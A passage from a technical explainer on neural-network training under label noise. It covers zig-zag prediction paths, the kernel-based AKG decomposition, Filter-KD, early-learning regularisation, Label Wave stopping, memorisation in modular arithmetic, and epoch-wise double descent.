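| A clear picture of a plane | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.14 |
| A picture that could show a plane or a ship | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.62 |
| A horse | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.21 |

The maximum is 1.41, for an example that certainly belongs to one class and has the label of another.

Ren and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on 5,000 artificial examples and recorded its predictions throughout training. They plotted the predictions for each example as a path in a triangle, with one corner for each class and equal probabilities at the centre. The paths of two easy examples went quickly to the corner for their label. The path of a medium-difficulty example also went to its label's corner, but drifted slightly towards the example's true probabilities on the way. The path of a hard example first approached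 its true probabilities, then turned and ended at the corner for its label.

Four paths might not be typical, so the researchers also compared all the training examples at three points in training. At the start, most predictions were far from the true probabilities. When validation accuracy was highest, most were close. By the end, the network had nearly memorised the labels, so each prediction's error almost equalled the example's base difficulty. On this dataset, a single stopping point suited most examples, though Ren points out that the best stopping points for different examples could have been far apart.

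The zig-zag score summarises a path in one number. For each class other than the labelled one, it adds up the probabilities that the network assigned over the whole run, and then it takes the largest total. On four versions of the artificial dataset, examples with a higher base difficulty tended to have a higher score. Mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 also scored well above the average for the dataset.

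Despite its name, the score cannot detect whether a path changed direction. Suppose a network gives a mislabelled image of a horse a "horse" probability of 0.8 for 50 epochs and 0 for the next 50. The total for "horse" is 40, the same as for a constant probability of 0.4 over all 100 epochs. A high score shows only that the network gave a lot of probability to a class other than the label.

### Paths on photographs and news articles

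For CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues trained a ResNet18 for 200 epochs. To plot predictions over ten classes in a triangle, they used the probability of the correct class, the probability of the second most probable class, and the sum of the rest. An easy image reached the corner for its correct class well before the early-stopping point. They attribute the noise in the batch-by-batch paths of hard images to the complexity of the network and the data, and to the high learning rate early in training.

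To reveal the zig-zag, they replaced each prediction with an exponential moving average:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × new prediction

A smaller α smooths the path more. At α = 0.05, the value they used when training a second network on such averages, the influence of each prediction halves after about 14 updates, so isolated jumps almost disappear. But the average lags behind the raw predictions by about 19 updates, so a smoothed path shows the turn later than it happens.

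Ren found similar smoothed paths for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and for an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic. Some paths also zig-zagged on CIFAR-10 with unaltered labels. The images with these paths may be ambiguous, but their true class probabilities are unknown, so it is impossible to check whether the paths first moved towards those probabilities.

### How a training step on one example affects another

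The explanation rests on a formula for a single training step. Let u be the example that the network trains on, and o the example whose prediction the researcher observes. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss on u with respect to the network's class scores is prediction(u) − target(u), where the target is the label written as a list of ones and zeros. If J(x) contains the derivatives of the scores for x with respect to all the weights, a step of gradient descent changes the weights by

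Δw = η J(u)ᵀ (target(u) − prediction(u))

For a small learning rate η, this changes the scores for o by approximately J(o)Δw. Multiplying by the derivatives of the softmax function, A(o), gives the change in the probabilities:

change in prediction(o) ≈ η × A(o) × K(o, u) × (target(u) − prediction(u))

Here K(o, u) = J(o)J(u)ᵀ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a network with several outputs, it is a matrix instead of a single number.

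Ren calls this the AKG decomposition, where G is the gap between prediction and target. The thesis compares it to the analysis of forces in mechanics. The gap is the force, and it points from the network's current prediction for u towards the label of u. The gap shrinks as the network learns u, so training on an example that the network has already fitted hardly changes its predictions for other examples, however similar they are. The thesis also applies the decomposition to the fine-tuning of language models.

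K determines how much of this force reaches o. Its size measures how similar the two examples are for the network. This similarity often matches human judgement, but need not. In one demonstration, Ren took one large training step on an image of a handwritten 4. The step raised the probability of "4" for that image and for an image of a 9, but barely changed it for an image of a 0.

A adjusts the change according to the current prediction for o. The thesis states the formula for log probabilities, where A takes the push on each class and subtracts the average push over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. Raising all the scores equally therefore has no effect. For probabilities, A also multiplies each result by the current probability of the class, which makes a confident prediction harder to move. The sum of the diagonal entries of this A, a rough measure of its strength,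 is 0.67 when three classes are equally probable and 0.04 when their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

### A mislabelled horse and its neighbours

Over one epoch, the network trains once on the mislabelled example and once on every other example. If A and K change little in that time, the effects of these updates add up. Suppose a horse has the label "plane", and the training set contains five similar horses with correct labels. For simplicity, treat K as a number, equal to 1 for the mislabelled horse's effect on itself and 0.4 for each neighbour's effect on it. The table leaves out A and the learning rate.

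| Source of the pull | Plane | Ship | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early: all predictions are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)** | | | |
| Own label | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Five neighbours | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Net pull | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Later: the neighbours are at (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the example at (0.10, 0.05, 0.85)** | | | |
| Own label | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.85 |
| Five neighbours | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
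| Net pull | 0.88 | −0.07 | −0.81 |

Early on, the gaps between prediction and label are equally large for all the examples, and the five neighbours together outweigh the mislabelled horse's own label. Later, the network predicts the neighbours almost perfectly, so their gaps have nearly closed. The mislabelled horse's gap is now larger than at the start, because the network now predicts "horse" for it. The net pull is therefore towards its label, "plane", and the path turns in that direction.

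Including A changes the early pull to (0, −0.33, 0.33) and the later one to (0.15, 0.03, −0.18). The prediction still turns towards "plane", but more slowly than it would with the table's values. These figures describe two moments and do not simulate a whole run.

Treating K as a number is exact for a linear classifier, because K is then the dot product of the two inputs and never changes. According to Ren and colleagues, Sheng Liu and co-authors proved in 2020 that a similar pattern occurs in such a model. A zig-zag path can therefore arise without feature learning.

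### How reliable the neighbours' labels must be

The argument requires enough similar examples whose labels favour the true class. When all predictions are equal, the pull towards a class is the total weight of the examples with that label, minus a third of the weight of all the examples. If one of the five neighbours also has the label "plane", the net pull is (0.4, −1, 0.6), which still favours "horse". With two such neighbours it is (0.8, −1, 0.2), and the path heads towards "plane" from the start. The same happens if the horse has only two neighbours, even if both are labelled correctly. The prediction for an unusual photograph may therefore go straight to its label, whether or not the label is right.

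The neighbours' labels do not have to be mostly correct if the errors are spread over many classes. With ten classes and 80 per cent wrong labels, evenly distributed, about 20 per cent of the neighbours have the correct label and only about 9 per cent have any particular wrong one. This may explain why, in the preprint *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), a network trained with 80 per cent of the labels corrupted still predicted the original label for 83 per cent of the corrupted examples after five epochs. Errors that consistently replace one class with another should be much more harmful, because they all push the prediction towards the same wrong class.

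*Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks* (2021), an older study, also fits the account. It tracked the error on correctly labelled and mislabelled MNIST digits separately. During the first ten epochs or so, the error on correctly labelled digits fell along with the test error, while the error on mislabelled digits, measured against their wrong labels, rose slightly. The network was moving away from the wrong labels because the correct ones dominated its training. This did not happen when a large share of the labels were wrong.

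The preprint *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order in networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers, which fitted the wrong answers before the correct ones. Each training step used the whole training set. The neighbour argument applies poorly to arithmetic because two sums that share a number usually have different answers. At the start of training, examples that look similar to the network therefore help little with the correct answer.

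But the preprint also reports a similar order for a three-layer network on MNIST, where similar images usually do belong to the same class. The preprint suggests that with full-batch training, a mislabelled example can receive a stronger training signal than a correctly labelled one. The force-balance argument does not explain why this should reverse the order, because it adds up the effects of all the examples, whether they occur in one step or over an epoch. The MNIST result is therefore a counterexample, and it suggests that the approximate sum leaves out something that matters in some training settings.

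### Large steps and changing similarities

The formula is accurate only for small steps, because its error grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose three classes start with equal probabilities, and a step changes their scores by η × (0, −1, 1). At η = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of the third class from 0.333 to 0.367, which matches the exact softmax result. At η = 3, the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.33, while the exact result is 0.95. Real networks add further error because their scores do not change linearly with the weights.

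The formula is therefore least reliable early in the CIFAR-10 runs, when the learning rate is high. It also describes plain gradient descent, whereas many training methods use momentum, which carries part of each update into later steps. Ren acknowledges that the analysis does not account for momentum.

Adding up steps over many epochs also requires the kernel K to be somewhat stable. Researchers who study lazy training often assume that it is constant. Ren makes the weaker assumption that the ranking of similarities stays roughly the same. If training on a 4 affects 9s more than 0s at one point, it should still do so later, even if both effects have grown.

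To check this, Ren trained a network on MNIST for 1,000 epochs and recorded the average size of K between the digit classes. In the thesis, Ren calls the first 30 epochs or so "a bit messy". After that, the size of K still changed a lot, but the ranking of the classes remained fairly stable. Pairs such as 4 and 9, or 5 and 8, continued to affect each other strongly.

This check supports the assumption for averages over whole classes. But the path of a mislabelled horse depends on particular neighbours, whose ranking could change while the class averages stay in order. Timing is also a problem, because predictions often move towards the true class early in training, when the kernel is least stable.

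Other experiments confirm that the kernel changes most at the beginning of training. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Fort and colleagues in which the kernel changed rapidly for a few epochs and then much more slowly. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), which extends that workshop paper, Zhou, Yang and colleagues examined this early period in two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the copy's weights and kept training both on the same sequence of batches. The original and the copy later disagreed on many test images if the change was made early, but stayed close together if it was made late. Zhou and colleagues call the early period chaotic because of this sensitivity.

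They also compared the kernel at different moments of a single run, using the distance

1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where K₁ and K₂ are the kernels for the same set of examples at two moments. Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not affect this distance, so it measures changes in the pattern of similarities and ignores overall growth. The pattern changed greatly during the chaotic period, which ended after roughly 100 to 500 steps in a ResNet-20 and about 2,500 steps in a VGG-16. With batches of 128 images, a common size, 2,500 steps would be about six epochs.

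The kernel kept changing after that. Its distance from the kernel at a chosen later moment grew at first and then levelled off, so Zhou and colleagues describe it as moving within a narrow cone. These later changes still helped. When the researchers switched to linearised training, which holds the kernel fixed, for the rest of the run, test accuracy was generally better the later they switched.

The ranking can be fairly stable when the cone is narrow, but this isn't guaranteed. The distance is measured over the whole kernel, so it could stay small even if the kernel changed a lot for a few examples. The time the kernel takes to settle also varies. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), the kernel of an image transformer took 50 to 200 epochs of an 800-epoch run to settle, although this was measured on only ten training examples.

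Even with an unstable kernel, a prediction can still move first towards the true class if similar examples affect each other more than dissimilar ones do at the time. Their exact ranking can keep changing. Ren and colleagues found signs of this on their artificial data, where K was already larger for similar inputs before training began. They expect a changing kernel to produce more complicated zig-zags, but think the basic explanation holds as long as the changes are not too frequent.

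Changes in the kernel might also contribute to the turn. The preprint *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) measured similarity with a normalised version of the kernel and tracked the 100 nearest neighbours of selected examples. The neighbours changed markedly during training, and by the end most had the same label as the selected example. If this also happens to mislabelled examples, the neighbours of a horse labelled "plane" would gradually change from horses to planes. The pull towards "horse" would then weaken both because the network has learned the other horses and because they are less similar to the mislabelled one under the kernel. Ren's class averages cannot separate these effects; doing so would require measuring K between individual mislabelled examples and their neighbours before and after the turn.

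## How networks correct wrong labels, and when they memorise them

If the neighbour argument is right, a network trained on partly mislabelled photographs will first correct the wrong labels and later memorise them. In modular arithmetic with strong weight decay, the network can instead memorise the wrong answers first, then learn the rule, and only then drop the wrong answers. Stopping training early therefore preserves the corrections on photographs, but in modular arithmetic it can leave the wrong answers memorised.

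### Photographs: correction first

In the experiment by Ren and colleagues with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, the network corrected about 70 per cent of the wrong labels by the early-stopping point but later memorised them all. In his thesis, Ren calls this ability to correct labels "auto noisy-label fixing". When the researchers used a moving average of each image's past predictions instead of the latest one, the share of wrong labels corrected rose to over 80 per cent. So for some images, the network usually predicted the true class but predicted another at the stopping point.

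Ren and colleagues also tested averaging on images without artificial label errors. They used CIFAR10H, a set of 10,000 images, each labelled by many people, so the share of votes for each class approximates its true probability. Before the network overfitted, its averaged predictions were slightly closer to the votes than its latest predictions. The difference was larger for the most difficult images.

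The same order appears when wrong labels are much more common. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Sheng Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but it eventually memorised the wrong labels.

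### Filter-KD: training a second network on averaged predictions

The corrections are useful only if they are preserved. Ren and colleagues preserve them with knowledge distillation, in which a teacher network supplies the training targets for a student network. The targets are class probabilities, so they can represent uncertainty about a label. The two networks can have the same design.

Networks should learn better from targets that are closer to the true class probabilities. Ren and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where those probabilities were known, by training networks on targets at various distances from them. Accuracy on new data fell almost steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

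Their method, Filter-KD, works as follows:

1. Create a table with one row per training example and one column per class, and fill it with the untrained teacher's predictions.
2. Train the teacher on the original labels. Whenever an example comes up, replace its row with 95 per cent of the old row plus 5 per cent of the teacher's current prediction.
3. Stop when performance on validation data stops improving.
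4. Train the student from scratch, with the rows of the table as its targets.

Suppose the table's row for a horse labelled "plane" is (0.15, 0.05, 0.80) for plane, ship and horse. In the last epoch before stopping, the teacher's prediction jumps to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). A student that learns from the final teacher would learn "plane". The row changes only to (0.19, 0.05, 0.76), so a student trained with Filter-KD would still learn "horse".

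Ren and colleagues tested the method on TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, after flipping some of the training labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Share of labels flipped | Ordinary training | Student of an early-stopped teacher | Filter-KD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
| 5% | 53.0 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| 10% | 52.0 | 53.0 | 55.5 |
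| 20% | 30.5 | 36.6 | 40.8 |

Filter-KD gained 2.4 points over ordinary training even without flipped labels, so label correction may not explain the whole benefit, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. The gain of 10.3 points with 20 per cent of labels flipped needs some caution, because ordinary training lost only one point between 5 and 10 per cent but more than 21 between 10 and 20 per cent.

The method's main drawback is the memory its table needs, which grows with the number of examples and the number of classes. Averaging the teacher's weights would avoid the table, but Ren and colleagues found that this did not produce a better teacher.

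### Why correct labels dominate at first

In Liu and colleagues' proof for a linear classifier, the data form two clusters in a high-dimensional space, centred at v and −v, and an example's true class is its cluster. Each label has probability Δ of being replaced by a random one, which is right half the time, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. With n examples, the number of dimensions must be between (1 − Δ/2)n and n. For 1,000 examples and Δ = 0.4, that means between 800 and 1,000 dimensions and about 200 wrong labels.

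The theorem applies when the clusters are tight enough. For a time of order 1/η, where η is the learning rate, training moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, and its accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises. Meanwhile, the correctly labelled examples contribute less and less to the gradient, and the mislabelled ones more and more. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

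A simplified calculation shows why progress towards the correct boundary stops. Suppose the classifier gives every example the same probability q for its true class. Each correctly labelled example then pulls the weights towards v with strength 1 − q, and each mislabelled one pulls them away with strength q. With 20 per cent wrong labels, the net pull is

0.8(1 − q) − 0.2q = 0.8 − q

The pull is 0.3 at the start, when q = 0.5, and disappears when q reaches 0.8, the share of correct labels. To reduce the loss further, the classifier has to use the other directions, in which each example deviates differently from its cluster's centre. With hundreds of such directions, it can fit each wrong label separately.

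Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network that learns its own features. Each of their inputs has two parts: a signal, which is a fixed pattern whose sign gives the true class, and a random pattern that differs from example to example. Let γ be the strength with which the network has learned the signal, and ρ the strength with which it has learned a given example's random pattern. The network's score for the example's training label is then approximately

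γ + ρ if the label is correct, and ρ − γ if it is wrong.

A positive score means the network predicts the label. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, a correct label scores 1.6 and a wrong one scores −0.4, so the network predicts the correct label but not the wrong one. Han and colleagues proved that γ exceeds every ρ at the end of the first stage, so the network then predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the random patterns of many mislabelled examples become stronger than the signal, and the network memorises their labels.

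According to the theory, test error is extremely small at the end of the first stage if the inputs have enough dimensions. By the time the training loss has converged, test error is at least half the rate of label flips (or half the lower rate, if the two classes differ), so at least 10 per cent when 20 per cent of labels are flipped. But this lower bound depends on the unusual assumption that the test inputs contain random patterns copied from the training examples. Han and colleagues use these copies to represent misleading features that recur in real data, such as backgrounds.

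They also trained an image network to distinguish planes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels flipped. The share of wrong labels it reproduced fell at first, then rose to 100 per cent. They then estimated how much each pixel contributed to the network's predictions for mislabelled images. At epochs 1 and 41, the influential pixels traced wings and the outlines of cars. At epochs 81 and 121, they were scattered and included parts of the background. This fits the theory, though these pixel estimates only approximate what a network uses.

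### Keeping the corrections in a single run

Early-learning regularisation, the method that Liu and colleagues developed from their analysis, does not need a second network. It keeps a running average t of the network's predictions for each example and adds a term to the loss:

cross-entropy + λ × average of log(1 − p · t)

Here p is the current prediction and λ sets the strength of the added term. This term falls as p and t agree more closely, so minimising it pushes the network's predictions towards its earlier ones.

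For the horse labelled "plane", let p be (0.10, 0.05, 0.85), t be (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and λ be 3. The table shows how the two parts of the loss push the scores for the three classes.

| Source of the push | Plane | Ship | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the label "plane" | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.85 |
| Early-learning term | −0.59 | −0.29 | 0.88 |
| Total | 0.31 | −0.34 | 0.03 |

The added term cancels the push away from "horse" and removes about two thirds of the push towards "plane". Once the network has learned the correctly labelled examples, their cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes, but the added term keeps them influential.

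On CIFAR-10, the method raised test accuracy from 82 to 89 per cent with 40 per cent random label noise, and from 54 to 74 per cent with 80 per cent noise. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1 to 72.9 per cent. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from shopping websites with labels derived from the surrounding text, and about 38 per cent of the labels are wrong.

Another approach is to discard suspicious examples. Early in training, a network's predictions differ from the wrong labels, so mislabelled examples tend to have a higher loss. In the model of Han and colleagues, a loss threshold of log 2, about 0.69, perfectly separates correctly labelled from mislabelled examples at the end of the first stage. The scores of 1.6 and −0.4 from the earlier example correspond to losses of 0.18 and 0.91. Real data do not separate so cleanly. Liu and colleagues also warn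 that the remaining examples tend to be easy ones, from which the network learns little and which may not represent the full variety of the data.

### Early stopping without validation data

The simplest way to keep the corrections is to stop training before the network memorises the wrong labels. Han and colleagues point out that nobody can compute when the first stage ends for a real dataset, and they recommend stopping when validation accuracy peaks. However, setting aside validation data leaves fewer examples for training, and the validation labels may also be wrong.

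*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, a method for deciding when to stop training that requires only the training set. Label Wave counts how many training examples the network classifies differently from one epoch to the next, averages this count over several epochs, and selects the network at the first minimum of the average. It never compares the predictions with the labels, so it can be used without identifying which labels are wrong.

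The count falls at first because the network's predictions become more stable as it learns general patterns. It rises when the network begins to fit wrong labels, which also disturbs its predictions for other images. In one run on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent random label noise, the network classified more than half of the correctly labelled training images inconsistently over eight epochs during this period. The count later fell again as the network memorised individual labels. Its first minimum coincided closely with the lowest test error.

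In a comparison at the same noise level, the networks Label Wave selected had an average test accuracy of 81.6 per cent, just below the 81.8 per cent possible with the best stopping points. Setting aside 20 per cent of the training data for validation gave 78.9 per cent, and setting aside 5 per cent gave 80.3 per cent. Much of Label Wave's advantage may come from training on the data that validation would have used, but Yuan and colleagues also report that their count ranked the candidate networks more accurately than a validation set of the same size.

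Label Wave does not work when there are few or no wrong labels. Test error may then keep falling throughout training, and the count may have no clear minimum. Yuan and colleagues note that early stopping may be unnecessary in such cases.

### Arithmetic: memorisation first

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a network on addition modulo 97 with some of the training answers corrupted. The network had one layer of 500 hidden units that square their input, and it trained for 2,000 steps, each using the whole training set. In their main example, the training set was half of all possible pairs, about 4,700, and 35 per cent of them had random answers. The outcome depended on the strength of weight decay.

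| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Coexistence |
| 5 | Between 70 and 90% | Near 100% | Partial inversion |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Full inversion |
| 20 | About 65%, then down to chance | 100%, then down to chance | Forgetting |

In coexistence, the network reproduces the wrong answers in its training set but still adds new pairs correctly, as Power and colleagues also found. In partial inversion, the network gives the true sum for some of the corrupted pairs, and in full inversion it does so for nearly all of them. Training accuracy falls below test accuracy because each of these true sums counts as an error. Someone who looked only at training accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network with a weight decay of 15 had learned less than the one without weight decay.

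With regularisation (weight decay or another measure against overfitting), the network corrected the wrong labels late. It first reached high accuracy on both the training and the test data, and then its training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100 to about 65 per cent as it unlearned the wrong answers. Stopping as soon as both accuracies were high would have left the wrong answers in place, even though such a drop would normally look like a failure.

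The circuit-efficiency account plausibly explains the late correction, because strong decay can penalise the weights that store wrong answers by more than those weights reduce the training loss. But the decay in this experiment was extremely strong. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 15, a weight would halve in four or five steps if no gradient opposed the decay, compared with 693 steps in the repeat of Nanda and colleagues' experiment. The result does not show that mild weight decay would eventually remove memorised labels from an image network.

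Correction does not always require weight decay. Doshi and colleagues saw partial inversion without any explicit regularisation when the network had enough training data. When they corrupted most of the answers or used very little data, the network memorised its training set and did no better than chance on new pairs.

### Which neurons hold the wrong answers

Neurons that add have weights with a single frequency, which allowed Doshi and colleagues to separate them from neurons that memorise. They broke down each neuron's weights into frequencies and calculated the inverse participation ratio:

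IPR = Σ|a|⁴ / (Σ|a|²)²

where the a's are the strengths of the individual frequency components. The ratio is 1 if a single component accounts for all the weights, 0.5 if two contribute equally, and 1/97, about 0.01, if all 97 do. Each neuron's score is the average over its weights for the first number, the second number and the answer.

In the coexistence network, the neurons formed two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. To test what each group does, Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers but remained accurate on new pairs and on the uncorrupted training pairs. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, it lost the ability to add but still reproduced the wrong answers. These results are strong evidence that the network stores the rule and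 the exceptions in largely separate neurons.

The same scores show that regularisation methods suppress the wrong answers in different ways. Weight decay turns most of the memorising neurons into neurons that help with addition. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, has a similar effect. Doshi and colleagues' explanation is that several of the 500 neurons can share a frequency, so the general solution survives the loss of a few, while memorised answers are more fragile. With too much dropout, the network can neither learn the rule nor memorise all its training data.

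Batch normalisation leaves the memorising neurons in place but reduces their influence. It gives each neuron's output an adjustable multiplier, and training made these multipliers larger for high-scoring neurons than for low-scoring ones. Part of the benefit came from training on small random batches, since smaller batches led to more correction even without explicit regularisation.

These differences depend on the network's design. Full inversion required weight decay in one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks. Dropout mostly prevented these networks from learning, and batch normalisation led only to coexistence.

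### Errors that a network cannot correct

Both kinds of correction rely on a pattern in the correct labels that the wrong ones lack. Doshi and colleagues' experiments and Han and colleagues' theory cover only random errors. Human errors are more systematic, because people tend to confuse the same classes. Yuan and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 40 per cent of which were wrong. At the best stopping point, test accuracy was 76 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the same share of random errors.

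They saw a much larger difference at high noise rates when the errors depended on the image's content, so that similar images were more likely to share a wrong label. At 40 per cent noise, the best test accuracy was 78 per cent, close to the result for random errors. At 80 per cent, it was 21 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for random errors. These figures measure accuracy on new images, not the share of labels corrected, but they are what one would expect if similar images with the same wrong label reinforce each other.

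Systematic errors do less harm when correct labels outnumber them. When Liu and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of labels according to class, early-learning regularisation reached 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as with random flips. Too many random errors can also make correction harder. Ren and colleagues found that Filter-KD's advantage shrank at very high noise rates, which they attribute to unreliable labels on similar images. Labels on images with few similar examples are hard to correct at any noise rate, as the neighbour argument implies.

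Label correction can also remove labels that are correct but improbable. Suppose that 1,000 patients have nearly identical scans and 20 of them have a disease that the scan barely shows. Early in training, a network will predict "healthy" for all 1,000, just as it would if the 20 labels were mistakes. Its probabilities may be accurate, because a 2 per cent chance of disease is the right estimate from the scan alone. But replacing the 20 labels with the network's most probable class, or discarding those patients because their loss is high, would delete every case of the disease from this group. Nobody can distinguish these labels from errors using the training data alone, so someone has to check them against other evidence, such as a biopsy.

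## Test error that rises and falls again within one run

When a network memorises the wrong labels in its training set, its test error usually rises. In some runs the error later falls again, even though the network still reproduces the wrong labels. This rise and fall is called epoch-wise double descent. OpenAI, summarising the 2019 work by Nakkiran and colleagues, wrote that longer training can reverse overfitting.

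### When the second fall occurs

Researchers usually demonstrate this rise and fall in test error by training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with 10 to 20 per cent of the labels wrong, for 1,000 to 4,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001.

According to OpenAI, test error in model-wise double descent peaks for networks that can barely fit the training set, and both smaller and larger networks do better. Nakkiran and colleagues connected this pattern to the rise and fall within one run through effective model complexity, roughly the largest training set that a given training procedure can fit. Effective complexity increases with both network size and training time, so during training a single network can pass through the point where it can barely fit the training set.

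Test error falls a second time only if the network is large enough to fit its training data. A smaller network never passes the critical point, according to the commentary *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*. More data moves the critical point towards larger networks and longer runs, which can make some networks worse. In one translation experiment, networks of intermediate size did worse when trained on 4.5 times as much data.

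However, the ability to fit the data is not sufficient. In the preprint *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent wrong labels and measured the loss separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled images.

| Hidden layers | Length of the run | Network fits only correct labels | Test loss after that |
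|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 100,000 epochs | Until epoch 100 | Rises until about epoch 7,000, then falls |
| Four | 1,000,000 epochs | Until epoch 100 | Levels off |
| Two | 1,000,000 epochs | Until epoch 300 | Rises and does not recover |

By the end, all three networks had fitted both the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest showed a second fall. Its test loss also began to fall before the network had fully fitted the training data.

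### Features learned at different speeds

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, explain the curve with a linear student and teacher, the kind of model that Levi and colleagues later used for grokking. The student receives some features at full strength and others much more faintly. Gradient descent learns the strong features first and overfits them while it has hardly begun on the faint ones. The student's test error is

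½(1 + Q − 2R)

where R measures how well the student's weights agree with the teacher's, and Q is their squared size, both adjusted for the strength of the features. An untrained student has R = Q = 0 and an error of 0.5. A perfect copy has R = Q = 1 and an error of zero. Fitting noise in the labels increases Q without increasing R, so it raises the error.

A simplified version with two groups of features shows the full sequence. Suppose fast and slow features each account for half of the teacher's output, and fitting the label noise eventually adds 0.4 to the squared size of the fast weights. If f and s are the fractions of the fast and slow features learned so far, R = 0.5f + 0.5s and Q = 0.9f² + 0.5s². Each training step closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap for the fast features and 0.01 per cent for the slow ones.

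| Step | Fast features learned | Slow features learned | R | Q | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 55% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 450 | 99% | 4% | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 39% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 30,000 | 100% | 95% | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.20 |

Up to step 80, the student mostly learns what the fast features have in common with the teacher. Between steps 80 and 450, it fits the noise in those features, and the test error rises. Learning the slow features then lowers the error to 0.20. All of the remaining error comes from the noise, which the student never unlearns.

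The features must be learned at different speeds, but the difference can't be too large. When Pezeshki and colleagues made the strong features 100,000 times as strong as the faint ones, the student practically never learned the faint ones, and the curve showed ordinary overfitting. In their formulas, learning speed grows with the square of a feature's strength, so features 100 times as strong are learned 10,000 times as fast, although they write 100 times in the text.

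Weight decay can remove the second fall. In the linear model, stopping after t steps has about the same effect as a weight penalty of strength 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate. Weight decay of strength λ adds to this penalty, so it acts like a limit of roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. With strong decay, the student learns the fast features without overfitting them. With moderate decay, it overfits them but never learns the slow ones, which need large weights. Test error can fall twice only when decay is weak. Pezeshki and colleagues found the same three outcomes in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent wrong labels, averaged over 50 random starting points.

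Pezeshki and colleagues cite a 2020 theoretical study that also supports the role of speed. In it, Heckel and Yilmaz traced the hump to layers that learn at different speeds and removed it by adjusting the learning rates of individual weights. However, a ResNet18 is not linear, and matching curves do not establish which of its features are learned slowly.

### What the network gains during the second fall

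If slow features cause the second fall, a network should not simply recover the test examples it lost during the rise. It should learn different ones. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, checked this by comparing a network's predictions at each epoch e with those at the end of training:

final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L − F

L is the share of test examples that the network gets wrong at epoch e but right at the end, and F is the share that it gets right at epoch e but wrong at the end. If accuracy is 80 per cent at the first peak and 83 per cent at the end, F could be zero and L 3 per cent, or F could be 7 per cent and L 10 per cent.

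In a run with wrong labels, the network never again correctly classified many of the test examples it lost as test error rose. It had previously misclassified most of the examples it gained during the second fall. Most of the difficult training examples it fitted in this late period had correct labels. Stern and colleagues conclude that the network learns general but difficult patterns from these examples while also fitting irrelevant details of the mislabelled ones.

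Losses of this kind also occurred without added label noise, in several image networks whose overall test accuracy kept improving. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, larger networks lost more examples than smaller ones, even though their accuracy was about the same. The process that makes test error rise and fall may therefore also operate in runs where the overall error never rises.

A network can reproduce wrong labels with little harm to its other predictions, which is called benign overfitting. Different speeds do not fully explain this. Kubo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the hidden layers by comparing the average internal signals for correctly labelled and mislabelled images in each class. For example, they compared frogs labelled "frog" with frogs labelled as something else. The two averages grew apart during training, especially in the layers near the output. Test images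 that the network classified correctly produced signals close to those of correctly labelled training images.

This separation would let a network store the exceptions without disturbing how it handles ordinary frogs. In the largest network, it began around epoch 1,000, well before the test loss started to fall. But the network with four hidden layers separated the signals about as well, and its test loss did not fall a second time, so separation is not sufficient either. Kubo and colleagues link the late improvement to a single very large internal signal, but that signal appeared in all three networks, so it is not sufficient on its own.

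### Separating the representation from the readout

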